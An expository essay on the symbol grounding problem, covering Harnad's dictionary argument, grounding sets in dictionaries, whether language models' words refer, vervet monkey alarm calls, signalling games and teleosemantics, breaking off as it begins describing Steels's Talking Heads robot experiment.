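# How words get their meaning from bodies, environments and communities, and whether language models' words have it

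## Symbols, grounding and the dictionary problem

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how words and other symbols come to be about things in the world. A symbol is a sign that has an arbitrary form and combines with other signs by rules. The word "cat" neither looks nor sounds like a cat, so something other than its form has to connect it with the animal. "Grounding" is the general name for that connection. Philosophers, psychologists and biologists have looked for it in bodies, environments and communities of speakers. Much of the recent argument has been about language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text and can write fluently about cats after training only on text.

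The problem also bears on what such models say about themselves. If a model outputs "I believe that Paris is in France", anyone treating the sentence as evidence of a belief needs to know whether the model's words have any meaning beyond what human readers give them.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, named the symbol grounding problem in a 1990 paper and illustrated it with a dictionary. Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every string of characters she looks up leads only to more characters. She could memorize which strings go with which and still not know that one of them names horses. The task is hardest if she knows no other language, because an English speaker might decipher the dictionary using what English words already mean to her. Harnad compared the learner's position to a merry-go-round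 that goes from symbol to symbol without ever reaching the things they refer to.

The dictionary does have meaning for people who read Chinese. Philosophers call this derived meaning, which a thing has because somebody interprets it that way. A knot in a handkerchief can mean "buy milk", but only while its owner remembers why she tied it. Intrinsic meaning would not depend on an outside interpreter. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) suggest telling the two apart by taking the interpreter away and seeing whether any meaning remains.

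Harnad was criticizing the symbolic AI of the time. A standard example is SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968. It took typed commands such as "Pick up a big red block" and moved simulated blocks around a simulated table. Winograd had written rules that tied "red" and "block" to features of the simulated objects, and the program itself only matched and rearranged symbols by their shapes. Any connection its words had to anything else came from Winograd, so on Harnad's view their meaning was derived.

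All this resembles the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. He imagines following a program by hand to answer questions in written Chinese, so well that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. He still understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Harnad presented his own problem as growing out of this one, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Searle asks whether the system understands, without explaining what understanding is, while Harnad asks whether the symbols inside the system mean anything, whatever understanding turns out to be. Searle's argument also targeted every kind of AI program, including neural networks, and he doubted that real machine intelligence was possible. Harnad's argument targeted only symbolic systems, and he thought the problem could be solved by connecting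 the symbols to neural networks that learn to pick out categories of things from sensory input.

### A dictionary as a graph

Part of the claim that a dictionary cannot teach a first language from scratch can be proved. An example is a dictionary of eight words with rather crude definitions. Only content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) count, because words such as "not", "a" and "or" have grammatical uses and do not name anything.

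| Word | Definition | Content words it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| big | not small | small |
| small | not big | big |
| animal | what a cat or a horse is | cat, horse |
| cat | a small animal | small, animal |
| horse | a big animal | big, animal |
| pony | a small horse | small, horse |
| kitten | a small cat | small, cat |
| kitty | a kitten | kitten |

We can draw an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define. "Kitty" doesn't help define any other word, so we can cross it out, and anyone who knows the other words can still work out its meaning from its definition. Now neither "kitten" nor "pony" helps define any remaining word, so we can cross those out too. Five words remain (big, small, animal, cat, horse), and each helps define another.

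A learner does not need all five. If she already knows "small" and "animal" from outside the dictionary, she can work out "big", then "cat" and "horse", then "pony" and "kitten", then "kitty". If she starts with "small" and "cat", she can work out "big", "kitten" and "kitty", but then gets stuck because "horse" and "animal" are each defined using the other. The only pairs that let her learn the whole dictionary are "small" with "animal" and "big" with "animal". No single word is enough, because the loop between "big" and "small" shares no word with the loop between "animal" and "cat".

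Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, a team that included Harnad, state this generally. Let V be all the words in the dictionary and U the words a learner already knows. A word is definable from U if every content word in its definition either belongs to U or is itself definable from U. Write Def(U) for everything definable from U. Then U is a *grounding set* when

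U ∪ Def(U) = V,

that is, when the known words and the words definable from them make up the whole dictionary.

A set passes this test exactly when it contains at least one word from every loop. If the learner knows no word in some loop, she can't learn any of them, because each one's definition uses another unknown word in the loop. If she knows a word in every loop, the unknown words form no loops among themselves, so she can already read the definition of at least one of them. She learns that word and repeats the step until none are left. Every complete dictionary has loops, because it is finite, and a reader who keeps moving from a word to one in its definition must eventually return to a word already passed. The learner must therefore learn at least one word from outside the dictionary.

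Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues measured how many words have to come from outside the dictionary for four English dictionaries. They ignored word order, grammar and function words, and kept only the first meaning of each word for each part of speech. They call the words that remain after the crossing-out the Kernel, and a smallest possible grounding set a MinSet.

| | Cambridge | Longman | Merriam-Webster | WordNet |
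|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words analysed | 25,132 | 31,026 | 91,388 | 85,195 |
| Kernel | 2,241 | 2,326 | 10,955 | 9,802 |
| Smallest grounding set found | 373 | 452 | 1,396 | 1,094 |

The Kernel makes up between 7 and 12 per cent of each dictionary, and the smallest grounding set about 1.5 per cent or slightly less. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in the worst case. The team computed exact minimum sets for Cambridge and Longman. For the two larger dictionaries, several days of computation produced only near-minimum sets, so the true figures there may be a little lower. Cambridge and Longman are learners' dictionaries whose editors meant to define everything with a control vocabulary of 2,000 words. The team found that the editors had not kept to it, but that a few hundred well-chosen words would have been enough.

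Each dictionary has one Kernel but a vast number of MinSets. Most of the Kernel is a Core, whose words are defined using only other Core words; "big" and "small" are examples in the toy dictionary. The rest of the Kernel is made up of small clusters of words that depend on one another for their definitions, which the team call Satellites; "animal", "cat" and "horse" form one. Every MinSet they computed contains words from both the Core and the Satellites. Core words are the most frequent and the ones people learn youngest, followed by Satellite words and then the rest of the dictionary, though the differences are not large.

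Core words are on average less concrete than Satellite words, so the deepest part of the dictionary is not a list of things one can point at. This does not fit neatly with the idea that children learn a MinSet by pointing at things and get the rest from definitions. An earlier analysis of the same kind, *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013), found that once the effect of learning age is removed, Kernel words are more abstract than the rest of the dictionary, although this did not hold for the Core or for the minimal sets. Harnad has since cautioned that adults write dictionaries for adults, and that children surely learn far more words from experience than the formal minimum.

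The proof shows that some words must get their meaning from something other than definitions, but not that they must get it from the senses. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues say that they assume sensorimotor learning (learning through perceiving and acting) and analyse only the verbal side. Besides definitions, text includes stories, arguments and instructions that record how people use words, and language models learn from these.

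### How a language model learns

Training begins by splitting text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Given the tokens so far, such as "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the token that came next in the text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that govern its calculations, so that "Paris" would be more probable next time. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, models such as GPT-3 had more than a hundred billion parameters and learned from hundreds of billions of words. As a result of this training, tokens that occur in similar contexts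 end up with vectors that lie close together.

Post-training comes next. People rate the model's answers, or a program checks whether the model has completed a task, and developers adjust the model further to make successful answers more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this stage can ground a model's internal states. Developers may also train the model on images. In one common method, the model learns to predict which pictures and captions belong together, so a photograph of a dog and the words "a dog" come to have similar vectors.

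A text-only language model resembles Harnad's dictionary. Trott observes in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* that such a model in effect "defines" each word by the words that occur around it. The model represents words as vectors, which are not arbitrary in the way the letters of "cat" are, because patterns of use shape them. But those patterns are still among words, so Coelho Mollo and Millière call this version of the problem the vector grounding problem.

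### Harnad's later verdict

Harnad (2024) firmly denies that language models' words are grounded, in a written dialogue with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Language Writ Large*. He distinguishes two ways to ground a word. Someone alone on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous but none obviously so, could learn to tell the kinds apart by trying them and experiencing the effects. Harnad calls this direct sensorimotor grounding. Alternatively, someone who already knows the kinds could describe the safe ones, which he calls indirect verbal grounding. The description works only if the listener already knows what its words refer to. Those words may have been learned from other descriptions, but the chain has to end in direct experience.

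On this view, the chain never ends in experience for a language model, so the model lacks both direct and indirect grounding. It can still supply indirect grounding to a person, who reads its description of a safe mushroom and understands it. A printed dictionary can do that too, and Harnad thinks the cases are alike. He calls both parasitic, since their words depend on what the dictionary's lexicographers or the writers of the model's training text knew.

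Harnad then has to explain why the models are so good, which he admits surprises him. He offers what he calls hunches about regularities in language that can be detected only in a very large body of text. What people say and do not say may, taken together, reflect the structure of the world they talk about. Their sentences may also reflect limits on what people can think, an idea he takes from Noam Chomsky. Such regularities would constrain what a model says and keep it sensible, but Harnad does not believe that they get the model out of the circle of words defined only by other words.

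Harnad also denies that adding a camera, wheels and arms to a language model would help. He argues that grounding has to go from the bottom up, category by category, while attaching sensors to a finished language model works from the top down. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio disagreed when Harnad gave a talk at Bengio's institute in Montreal. Bengio held that the models have another kind of understanding, and that the methods that produced their verbal ability were already being extended to sensory input.

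Harnad's case seems weaker here. Even if a learner needs some experience of things, that does not obviously settle when she needs it. His main argument is a puzzle about a robot that learned about cats by handling them and also contains a language model with thousands of sentences about cats. He asks what it would mean for the two vocabularies to merge, and concludes that they could not, and that the robot would merely consult the model as a person consults an encyclopedia. But he says he does not understand what would happen in such a system, which is a weak basis for calling the idea incoherent. If the robot's experience of cats changed how the language model's states for "cat" behave, it is hard to see why the order of events should rule out grounding.

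Part of the disagreement comes from the standard Harnad applies. He wants to explain human cognition, so his test is a robot whose verbal and physical abilities nobody could distinguish from a person's over a lifetime. In a blog exchange, *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, he insists that meaning and understanding are matters for models of human cognition and have nothing to do with how well a tool functions. His standard is reasonable for a theory of human minds, but it looks far too demanding as a test of whether one word in one system refers to cats. He also requires that it *feels like something* to mean or understand a sentence, which makes his question hard to distinguish from Searle's.

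Harnad says that GPT-4 lacks grounding completely. *Understanding AI* (2024), by contrast, treats grounding as a matter of degree along functional, social and causal dimensions, and concludes that language models already understand what they generate in an elementary sense. It helps to check whether these claims are about the same thing before weighing them against each other.

### Five things people call grounding

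Coelho Mollo and Millière find five senses of the word in the literature, and a system can have some without the others.

*Referential grounding* connects a representation to the thing it stands for. The word "Paris" and a map of Paris both have it, because each can carry information about the city.

*Sensorimotor grounding* connects a representation to perception or action. A football player's concept of the game is tied to the movement of kicking, the sight of a pitch and the sound of a struck ball.

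*Relational grounding* connects words to other words. Learning that bachelors are unmarried males gives "bachelor" part of its meaning through "unmarried" and "male". Dictionaries provide plenty of this grounding, and so does a language model's vector space, which also captures many looser relations that no dictionary lists.

*Communicative grounding* is what people do together in conversation to make sure they have understood each other. For example, if a bad telephone line cuts out half a sentence and the listener asks the speaker to repeat it, the two of them are grounding what was said.

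*Epistemic grounding* connects language to a store of information. MYCIN, an early expert system for blood infections, took a patient's symptoms, searched its medical rules and facts, and suggested a diagnosis. A chatbot that looks things up in a database before answering does something similar.

People often talk past each other because they confuse these senses of "grounding". An engineer who calls a chatbot grounded because it retrieves documents is not contradicting Harnad. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the referential sense is the one that matters for the Chinese dictionary problem, because the learner lacks a connection between the characters and the things they name.

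They also argue that sensorimotor grounding, Harnad's own solution, does not supply that connection. Linking the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog links one representation to another, which leaves open what makes the image an image of dogs. If the answer is that it resembles them, then the connection depends on resemblance, which needs its own defence.

This objection is strong against the idea that a word gets its meaning by being attached to a mental picture. It is weaker against the mushroom story, because the learner acts on real mushrooms and discovers her mistakes from the results, so her categories are constrained by something outside her head. But if this is what saves Harnad's account, the correction seems to be what matters, and the senses are how it reaches her. It remains an open question whether correction could reach her in some other way, such as through other people's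 reactions, and the dictionary proof cannot settle it.

### Two ways a belief report can fail

The model's output "I believe that Paris is in France" correctly reports a belief about Paris only if "Paris" is about the city and "believe" is about a state the model is really in. Either condition can fail while the other holds.

Suppose first that a language model's word "Paris" is connected only with other words. The learner with the Chinese dictionary may notice that one string of characters always appears in the entry for another, and may come to rely on that pattern. If she says that she relies on it, she is right about herself, but she has no belief about any city or country. The model could likewise have a stable internal state that treats "Paris is in France" as true and steers its other answers accordingly, and it might report that state accurately without having any belief about the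 city.

A speaker's words can refer to real things even when "I believe" doesn't report what the speaker believes. Suppose a hotel receptionist reads from a script, "I believe your room is ready." Her words are about a real room, which the guest can go and look at. But she has to say "I believe" to everyone, whatever she thinks, so the phrase is no guide to her state of mind. The same could be true of language models. Their training text is full of people writing "I believe", and a network that predicts such text will produce the phrase where a person would have used it. That is enough to explain why the phrase appears, whether or not it also reflects some state of the network.

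The two failures call for different evidence. Finding out whether "Paris" refers means examining how the model's states came to be related to the city, and what training did to establish or correct that relation. To test whether "I believe" reports anything, we need an account of what a belief is, and then we have to look for that state inside the model and check whether the report would change if the state did. An argument that the model's words refer therefore doesn't settle whether its self-reports report anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière are optimistic about reference but say explicitly that they are not claiming that language models understand or know anything.

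Getting the geography right does not settle either question, because "Paris is in France" is true whether a model outputs it, the receptionist reads it from a card, or the dictionary learner copies it out in characters she cannot read.

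## Monkey alarm calls and meaning in an evolutionary niche

Vervet monkeys, which live in eastern and southern Africa, give different alarm calls for different predators. They can't define the calls in words, so something other than a definition must connect a call with leopards. Like the mushroom eater on Harnad's island, a vervet that makes a mistake discovers it from what happens next, though the mistake may kill it. The calls are therefore a good case for studying how much meaning can come from an animal's interactions with its surroundings, without language.

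### Alarm calls without predators

Vervet monkeys' leopard alarm is a series of short tonal calls, their eagle alarm a low staccato grunt and their snake alarm a high-pitched "chutter". Thomas Struhsaker, who first described the calls in the 1960s, noticed that vervets reacted differently to each kind, but they might have been reacting to the sight of the predator. To test whether the calls alone were enough to cause these reactions, Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980), in *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, hid a loudspeaker near wild vervets in Kenya's Amboseli National Park and played recorded alarms when no predator was around.

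The team ran 88 trials and filmed the monkeys for ten seconds before and after each call. The table shows the results for monkeys on the ground. A trial counts if at least one monkey showed the response for longer after the call than before.

| Call played | Trials | Ran into a tree | Ran into cover | Looked up | Looked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Eagle | 14 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
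| Snake | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

These responses suit how each predator hunts. A monkey in a tree is fairly safe from a leopard's ambush, and one in a dense bush is hard for a swooping eagle to reach. A python on the ground is easier to avoid once a monkey has spotted it.

Many researchers then believed that animal calls expressed only how aroused the caller was. If so, a longer or louder alarm should have changed the response. The team therefore made long and short versions of each call, removed the differences in loudness in one set of trials, and used callers of both sexes and different ages. The main differences between responses still depended on the type of call. The team concluded that the calls were rudimentary semantic signals, which are about things in the outside world.

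They also recorded which animals set off natural alarms. Adults were selective, and 64 per cent of their 122 well-documented alarms were for leopards, martial eagles, pythons or baboons, although the monkeys regularly saw more than a hundred other species. Infants gave alarms to harmless things such as warthogs, pigeons and falling leaves, but their alarms still followed a pattern. They gave leopard alarms mostly to land mammals, eagle alarms to things in the air and snake alarms to snakes or long thin objects.

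### How specific are the calls?

Wheeler and Fischer (2012) point out in *Functionally referential signals* that the monkeys' original responses varied a good deal, though textbooks often describe one fixed response to each of the three calls. The table supports this, since fewer than half of the leopard alarms sent any monkey up a tree.

Some vervet alarm calls also sound like calls the monkeys give in other situations. *Vervets revisited* (Price, Wadewitz, Cheney, Seyfarth and colleagues, 2015) measured the acoustic features of vervet calls and used a statistical procedure to sort them by situation. For female calls to the three kinds of predator, the procedure identified the predator correctly 98.7 per cent of the time. Adding similar-sounding calls from fights lowered accuracy across all the situations to 71.4 per cent. Females chutter at rival groups as well as snakes, and they sometimes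 give the eagle grunt when quarrelling within their own group. Only their leopard call was clearly distinct from all the other calls.

Experiments elsewhere have not reproduced these responses well. For the master's thesis *Alarm calls of vervet monkeys*, Ducheminsky (2013) played alarms to two groups in South Africa and recorded 154 first responses from 62 trials. The monkey looked towards the loudspeaker in 94 of them, did nothing noticeable in 20 and tried to escape in only 40. Of the escape attempts, 22 suited the predator and 18 did not. The study was only a partial replication, because the groups were much larger than those at Amboseli, the monkeys were on average about 32 metres from the speaker instead of 15, and Ducheminsky played no snake alarms. Distance probably mattered, because monkeys were more likely to take evasive action when the call came from nearby.

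How vervets respond to an alarm call also depends on context. South African males bark at land predators and also during fights between groups. Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023), in *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, played the same male's bark to eight females, once while their group was confronting its neighbours and once when all was quiet. The females spent less time looking towards the speaker and scanning their surroundings during the confrontation, presumably because they already had an explanation for the bark. None of them ran for a tree or bush either time. With only eight animals and two recordings, the finding needs repeating, but it fits an incident one of the researchers had seen, in which a monkey away from the front line of a fight barely reacted to alarm barks while a jackal was stalking it, and escaped up a tree at the last moment.

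These results are evidence against treating an alarm call as a code word with one fixed response, but they are consistent with the call carrying information about predators. Ducheminsky compares the monkeys to a person who hears someone shout "fire", whose reaction also depends on the circumstances. Looking at the caller makes sense if a call is evidence of a leopard but not proof of one.

### What a predator is to a monkey

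The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the German word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and respond to. His best-known example was the tick, which waits on a plant until it smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin, then drops and uses warmth to find a place to feed. The tick does not respond to most of what a person would notice in the same meadow. A vervet's Umwelt is much richer, but also selective.

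The American psychologist James Gibson used the word *affordances* for the actions an environment makes possible for a particular animal. A tree affords climbing to a vervet but not to a zebra. Whether it affords safety depends on the predator. When vervets at Amboseli were already in a tree, an eagle alarm made at least one of them run out of it in 5 of 17 trials. Leopard and snake alarms never did. An eagle alarm could therefore send a monkey into a bush or out of a tree, depending on where the monkey was.

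On the ecological account, a call gets its meaning from its role in the relations between predators, prey and places of refuge. An adult elephant within earshot could in principle learn that the leopard alarm goes with leopards, but this would make little difference to what the elephant should do, whereas it may determine whether a vervet should stay on the ground. Price and colleagues suggest that vulnerability may also explain why male vervets seldom call at eagles and snakes, which are less of a threat to males.

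A vervet's needs and the predators around it make up much of its niche, the part of the environment that it depends on, responds to and helps to shape. The niche explains why some differences matter to a vervet and others don't, but not how a particular sound becomes associated with a particular danger when another sound would have worked as well.

### A game with two predators and two calls

The philosopher David Lewis gave a general answer in *Convention* (1969), using what he called a signalling game. Suppose leopards and eagles are equally likely to appear. A sender sees which predator is present and either barks or grunts. A receiver hears the call but can't see the predator, and either climbs a tree or hides in a bush. Both get a payoff of 1 if the receiver climbs for a leopard or hides for an eagle, and 0 otherwise.

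If the sender barks at both predators, the receiver can't tell from the bark which one is near. Whatever the receiver does will be right half the time, so the average payoff is 0.5. Game theorists call this *pooling*. If instead the sender barks at leopards and grunts at eagles, and the receiver climbs on hearing a bark and hides on hearing a grunt, the payoff is always 1. Lewis called this a *signalling system*. Swapping the bark and the grunt gives a second signalling system that works just as well, which is why the link between sound and predator is conventional.

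Pooling can also be stable. A sender gains nothing by starting to grunt at eagles if the receiver climbs whatever it hears, and a receiver gains nothing by starting to hide at grunts if nobody grunts. So we still need to explain how a signalling system could get started.

Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who developed Lewis's model in *Signals* (2010), showed that very simple learning can be enough. Suppose the sender has two urns, one for leopards and one for eagles, each containing one ball marked "bark" and one marked "grunt". The receiver has an urn for each call, each containing one "climb" ball and one "hide" ball. In every round, the sender draws from the urn for the predator it sees, and the receiver draws from the urn for the call it hears. Both put their balls back, and if the receiver's act was right, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it drew from.

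Here is one possible run. The last column gives the chance of success in the next round.

| Round | Predator | Call drawn | Act drawn | Result | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | – | 0.500 |
| 1 | Leopard | Bark | Climb | Success | 0.514 |
| 2 | Eagle | Bark | Climb | Failure | 0.514 |
| 3 | Eagle | Grunt | Hide | Success | 0.556 |
| 4 | Leopard | Bark | Climb | Success | 0.587 |
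| 5 | Eagle | Grunt | Hide | Success | 0.625 |

After round 5, the leopard urn holds three "bark" balls and one "grunt" ball, and the bark urn holds three "climb" balls and one "hide" ball. The eagle urn favours "grunt" and the grunt urn favours "hide" by the same three-to-one ratio. When a leopard appears, the pair succeeds if the signaller barks and the receiver climbs, with probability 3/4 × 3/4, or if the signaller grunts and the receiver climbs anyway, with probability 1/4 × 1/4. The total chance of success is 0.625, and it is the same for eagles.

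Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in 2009 that in this simplest game, with both states equally likely, the process reaches a signalling system with probability 1 in the long run, though early luck decides which one. But if one predator is much more common than the other, or there are more than two, learners can get stuck using the same call for different predators.

We can also measure how much a call tells the receiver. Skyrms compares the probability of each state before the signal, P(s), with its probability after the signal, P(s | m), and adds up over the states:

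I(m) = Σ P(s | m) × log₂ [P(s | m) / P(s)].

With pooling, a bark leaves the probability of a leopard at 1/2, so it carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. In a signalling system, a bark raises that probability from 1/2 to 1 and carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit. After the five rounds above, a bark raises the probability only to 3/4 and carries about 0.19 bits. The information a bark carries, in this sense, increases gradually as the convention forms.

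The urns are a poor model of how an individual vervet develops its calls, because young vervets don't seem to choose them by trial and error. But natural selection can have a similar effect: if monkeys that call and respond in matching ways leave more offspring, those ways become more common. The model also assumes that both players want the same outcome, which is more plausible for relatives under attack than for rivals competing over food.

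Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, warn that such models can make meaning look like a list that pairs signals with things. They partly attribute this to a change of emphasis between Lewis's book and Skyrms's. Lewis used "coordination" 138 times and "information" 11 times, while Skyrms used "information" 358 times and "coordination" 7 times. The difference in emphasis matters here because the bark in a signalling system carries one bit about the predator and one bit about what the receiver will do, and the mathematics doesn't determine whether it means "leopard" or "climb".

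### Function and error

Information is also inadequate as a theory of meaning because it can't be false. If infant monkeys give eagle alarms to eagles, pigeons and leaves, the call carries the information that one of these is probably present. But we want to say that an infant calling at a leaf has made a mistake.

Teleosemantics explains the mistake through biological function. A heart makes a thumping noise and pumps blood, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why hearts survived. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function, which is why we can call it defective. Ruth Millikan, who developed a theory of this kind from the 1980s onwards, applies the idea to both the mechanism that produces a signal and the mechanism that uses it, which she calls the producer and the consumer. In vervets, the producer is whatever makes a monkey call, and the consumer is whatever makes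 other monkeys respond. Both mechanisms survived because of what the consumer's response achieved when it succeeded. Roughly, the signal's content is the condition that had to hold for the response to succeed in that way.

Running up a tree in response to a leopard alarm saved monkeys in the past when a leopard was there, and wasted energy when none was. The presence of a leopard therefore helps explain why calling and climbing persisted, and a leopard alarm with no leopard is false. The playback experiments depended on false alarms, since the recordings prompted the monkeys to act as if a predator were near when none was.

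*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2023) uses a common example from philosophy, a frog that snaps at flies. If the frog snaps at a small pellet, its visual state has misrepresented the pellet, because frogs survived by catching prey. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they have no content in this sense because nothing in the tree uses them.

A signal can have a meaning even if it is usually wrong. Natural selection can preserve an alarm call that is mostly false if running for cover unnecessarily does little harm and missing a leopard can be fatal. Teleosemantics therefore differs from any view on which a signal means whatever it most often accompanies.

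It also makes meaning depend on historical facts that may be hard to discover. Leopard alarms may have survived partly because they warned other monkeys and partly because they drove leopards away. Isbell and Bidner (2016) fitted vervets and leopards in Laikipia, Kenya, with GPS collars and found that leopards within 200 metres quickly moved away after the monkeys called, but kept moving forward when the monkeys didn't call. If driving leopards away helped the call survive, the relevant consumer might be the leopard. Both explanations give the call similar content, since a leopard has to be there for either effect to do any good, but they differ on who the call is for.

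### "Eagle", "danger above" or "hide"?

Critics of teleosemantics say that selection can't determine which of several similar contents a signal has. When vervets benefited from an eagle alarm, there was an eagle, a danger from above, and a situation in which a monkey on the ground should hide. Each description fits the successful cases, so the history of selection seems to leave the call's meaning undetermined. The difficulty also arises in practice. Price and colleagues note that the original experiments left unclear whether the eagle alarm referred to a kind of raptor, an escape strategy or both.

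Millikan replies by asking what explains the hearer's success. Hiding helped because something was about to attack from the air, and it would have helped just as much against any other large raptor. That favours "danger above" over "martial eagle". Defenders of teleosemantics have not agreed on this answer. Karen Neander, who also defended the theory, looked instead at what the caller can detect, which for a vervet might be a large dark shape overhead.

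Millikan also rejects the choice between "danger above" and "hide". She argues that simple signals describe and direct at once, and that the two functions separate only in creatures that can store a description and use it in different ways later. This seems right to me as a point about English, because we are trying to translate the call into a language that has separate statements and commands. But if she is right, the call doesn't refer to eagles in quite the way the word "eagle" does.

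Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, suggests that natural selection linked each call directly with a behaviour, so that hearing the leopard alarm triggers climbing without any representation of a leopard. The evidence does not fit the simplest form of this idea. Vervets on the ground and in trees respond differently to the same eagle alarm, many respond by looking for more evidence, and the South African females took account of what else was going on. A trigger that allowed for all this would be hard to distinguish from a state that represents danger. Such a state would still be much coarser than a human concept of leopards, which nobody has shown that vervets have.

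### Icons, indices and symbols

Seyfarth and colleagues' findings led people to describe the alarms as symbols, mainly because an eagle alarm doesn't sound like an eagle. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished three kinds of sign. An *icon* resembles what it stands for, as a portrait does. An *index* has a physical or causal connection to it, as smoke does to fire. A *symbol* stands for its object through a convention or rule.

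The anthropologist Terrence Deacon argued in *The Symbolic Species* (1997) that vervet alarms are only indices, which point to predators because alarms and predators regularly occur together. If that stopped, the connection would fade. The word "eagle" keeps its meaning through long periods without eagles because it is also related to other words. It can follow "no" or "yesterday's", and it contrasts with "hawk". Vervets don't combine their alarms this way.

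Deacon illustrated the difference with Sherman and Austin, two chimpanzees that learned to ask for food and drink by pressing keys marked with abstract shapes. At first they learned each pairing of key and reward separately, and produced many useless combinations. Their trainers then spent a long time teaching them which combinations did not work, such as the key for pouring with the key for a solid food. After that, the chimpanzees could fit a new food into the system almost at once. Deacon argued that they no longer relied only on pairings between keys and things, because they had learned how the keys related to one another.

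Wheeler and Fischer reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. A convention could have been different, and its users learn it from each other, but monkeys seem to be born with the sounds of their calls and have little choice about which one to give. Fischer reports in a 2020 article that green monkeys, close relatives of the vervet, gave calls resembling vervet eagle alarms in response to a drone, for which they had no convention. Monkeys are much more flexible in how they respond to calls than in how they produce them, and learning clearly shapes their responses.

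*Emergence of self-organized symbol-based communication in artificial creatures* (Loula, Gudwin and colleagues, 2010) describes an artificial-life simulation, modelled on vervet monkeys, in which prey animals meet several kinds of predator. The creatures start without shared calls, and one that sees a predator it has no call for picks a call at random. If another creature hears a call and sees a predator at about the same time, it strengthens its link between the two. The link weakens when they fail to occur together. Creatures use strongly linked calls more often, so others hear those calls more often, and the population settles on common calls without any reward or correction for choosing the right one.

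In the simulation by Loula and colleagues, a creature that hears a call at first looks around for its cause. Once the link between call and predator is strong enough, the call alone makes the creature flee. Loula and colleagues then count the call as a symbol, because its effect no longer depends on seeing a predator. By Deacon's definition it is still an index, because the calls have no relations with one another. The simulation shows that a shared vocabulary can arise without anyone designing it. It is weaker evidence about where meaning comes from, because the programmers decided in advance what the predators were and which escape worked against each.

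Deacon's stricter definition is more useful here because a dictionary has relations among signs and an alarm system doesn't. But an index can still be about something. If the alarms have referential grounding without being symbols, then connecting signs with the world is separate from connecting them with one another. Deacon, much like Harnad, thought the connection with the world had to come first, but the vervets show only that it can exist without connections among signs.

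### Does meaning require a life?

Enactivists, who explain minds through the activity of living bodies, think that teleosemantics doesn't explain why anything means something *to* the monkey. Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson start from the fact that an organism has to keep rebuilding itself to exist. Sugar matters only to organisms that need it, and for a bacterium that does, swimming towards sugar is better than swimming away. On this view, meaning begins with such differences between better and worse for the organism itself, and a leopard matters to a vervet because the vervet can die.

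A language model does not maintain itself in this way, and a mistake about leopards does not endanger it. Cojocariu, who develops this objection in detail, accepts that training selects some internal states over others, but argues that it selects them for producing acceptable language, whereas the frog's states had to help the frog survive. He imagines settlers on Mars with a language model trained on Earth. The settlers soon use "outside" differently, because going outside unprotected would kill them. The model keeps recommending a step outside for some fresh air until somebody trains it on what the settlers write.

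Not all enactivists draw this conclusion. Wallis thinks that language models capture human practices from text, and that these practices ground the models' symbols even if the symbols don't refer to things. But he accepts that a system that has never tasted glue may fail to identify it as a bad pizza topping.

Defenders of teleosemantics can answer that their definition of a function requires a mechanism to persist because of what it did, not to belong to a living thing. Zubek and colleagues mention robots from Dario Floreano's group that communicate with coloured lights. Floreano's team put groups of robots in an arena with food and poison, and used the control programs of the more successful ones to make the next generation. Under some conditions the robots evolved lights that guided others to the food. The robots didn't eat and couldn't die, but those that responded to the lights did better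 because food was there, which is the same kind of explanation as for the monkeys. The experimenters did decide what counted as "food", as an enactivist will point out, but that concerns why they set up the selection, and the lights still tracked a real place in the arena that the robots could find or miss.

The two theories also disagree about a living thing with no history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact copy of a person. If the lightning produced a vervet instead, the new monkey would need to stay alive like any other, so an enactivist can say that leopards matter to it from the start. On Millikan's theory, its alarm calls mean nothing yet, because no ancestor's success explains them. Most people find this hard to believe, and Millikan accepts it as a drawback of her theory.

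I think the enactivists are right that a leopard can matter only to a creature with something at stake. But mattering to a creature is different from being about a leopard, and the robots suggest that a signal can be about its object without mattering to its user. The Mars example raises a separate problem, which would remain even if the model were alive, because changes on Mars reach its words only through other people's writing. Whether selection through text and human ratings can still make a model's states track the world depends on how training works, and the fact that the model isn't alive doesn't settle it.

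## Robots and children who come to share words

Vervet monkeys seem to be born with the sounds of their alarm calls, so the link between calls and predators is largely a product of natural selection. Nobody is born with the word "red", so a community has to settle on the word and what it covers, and each newcomer has to learn both from how other people behave. In the late 1990s the AI researcher Luc Steels and his colleagues in Brussels and Paris studied how a community could do this, using robots that began without any words or categories.

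### A guessing game for two cameras

Each robot in Steels (2015), in *The Talking Heads experiment*, is a camera that can turn, facing a white board with coloured shapes stuck to it. The agents are programs that take turns controlling the cameras. Two at a time play a guessing game, in which the speaker uses a word to get the hearer to pick out one of the shapes. This resembles a signalling game, except that the hearer can see the scene too. A round goes like this:

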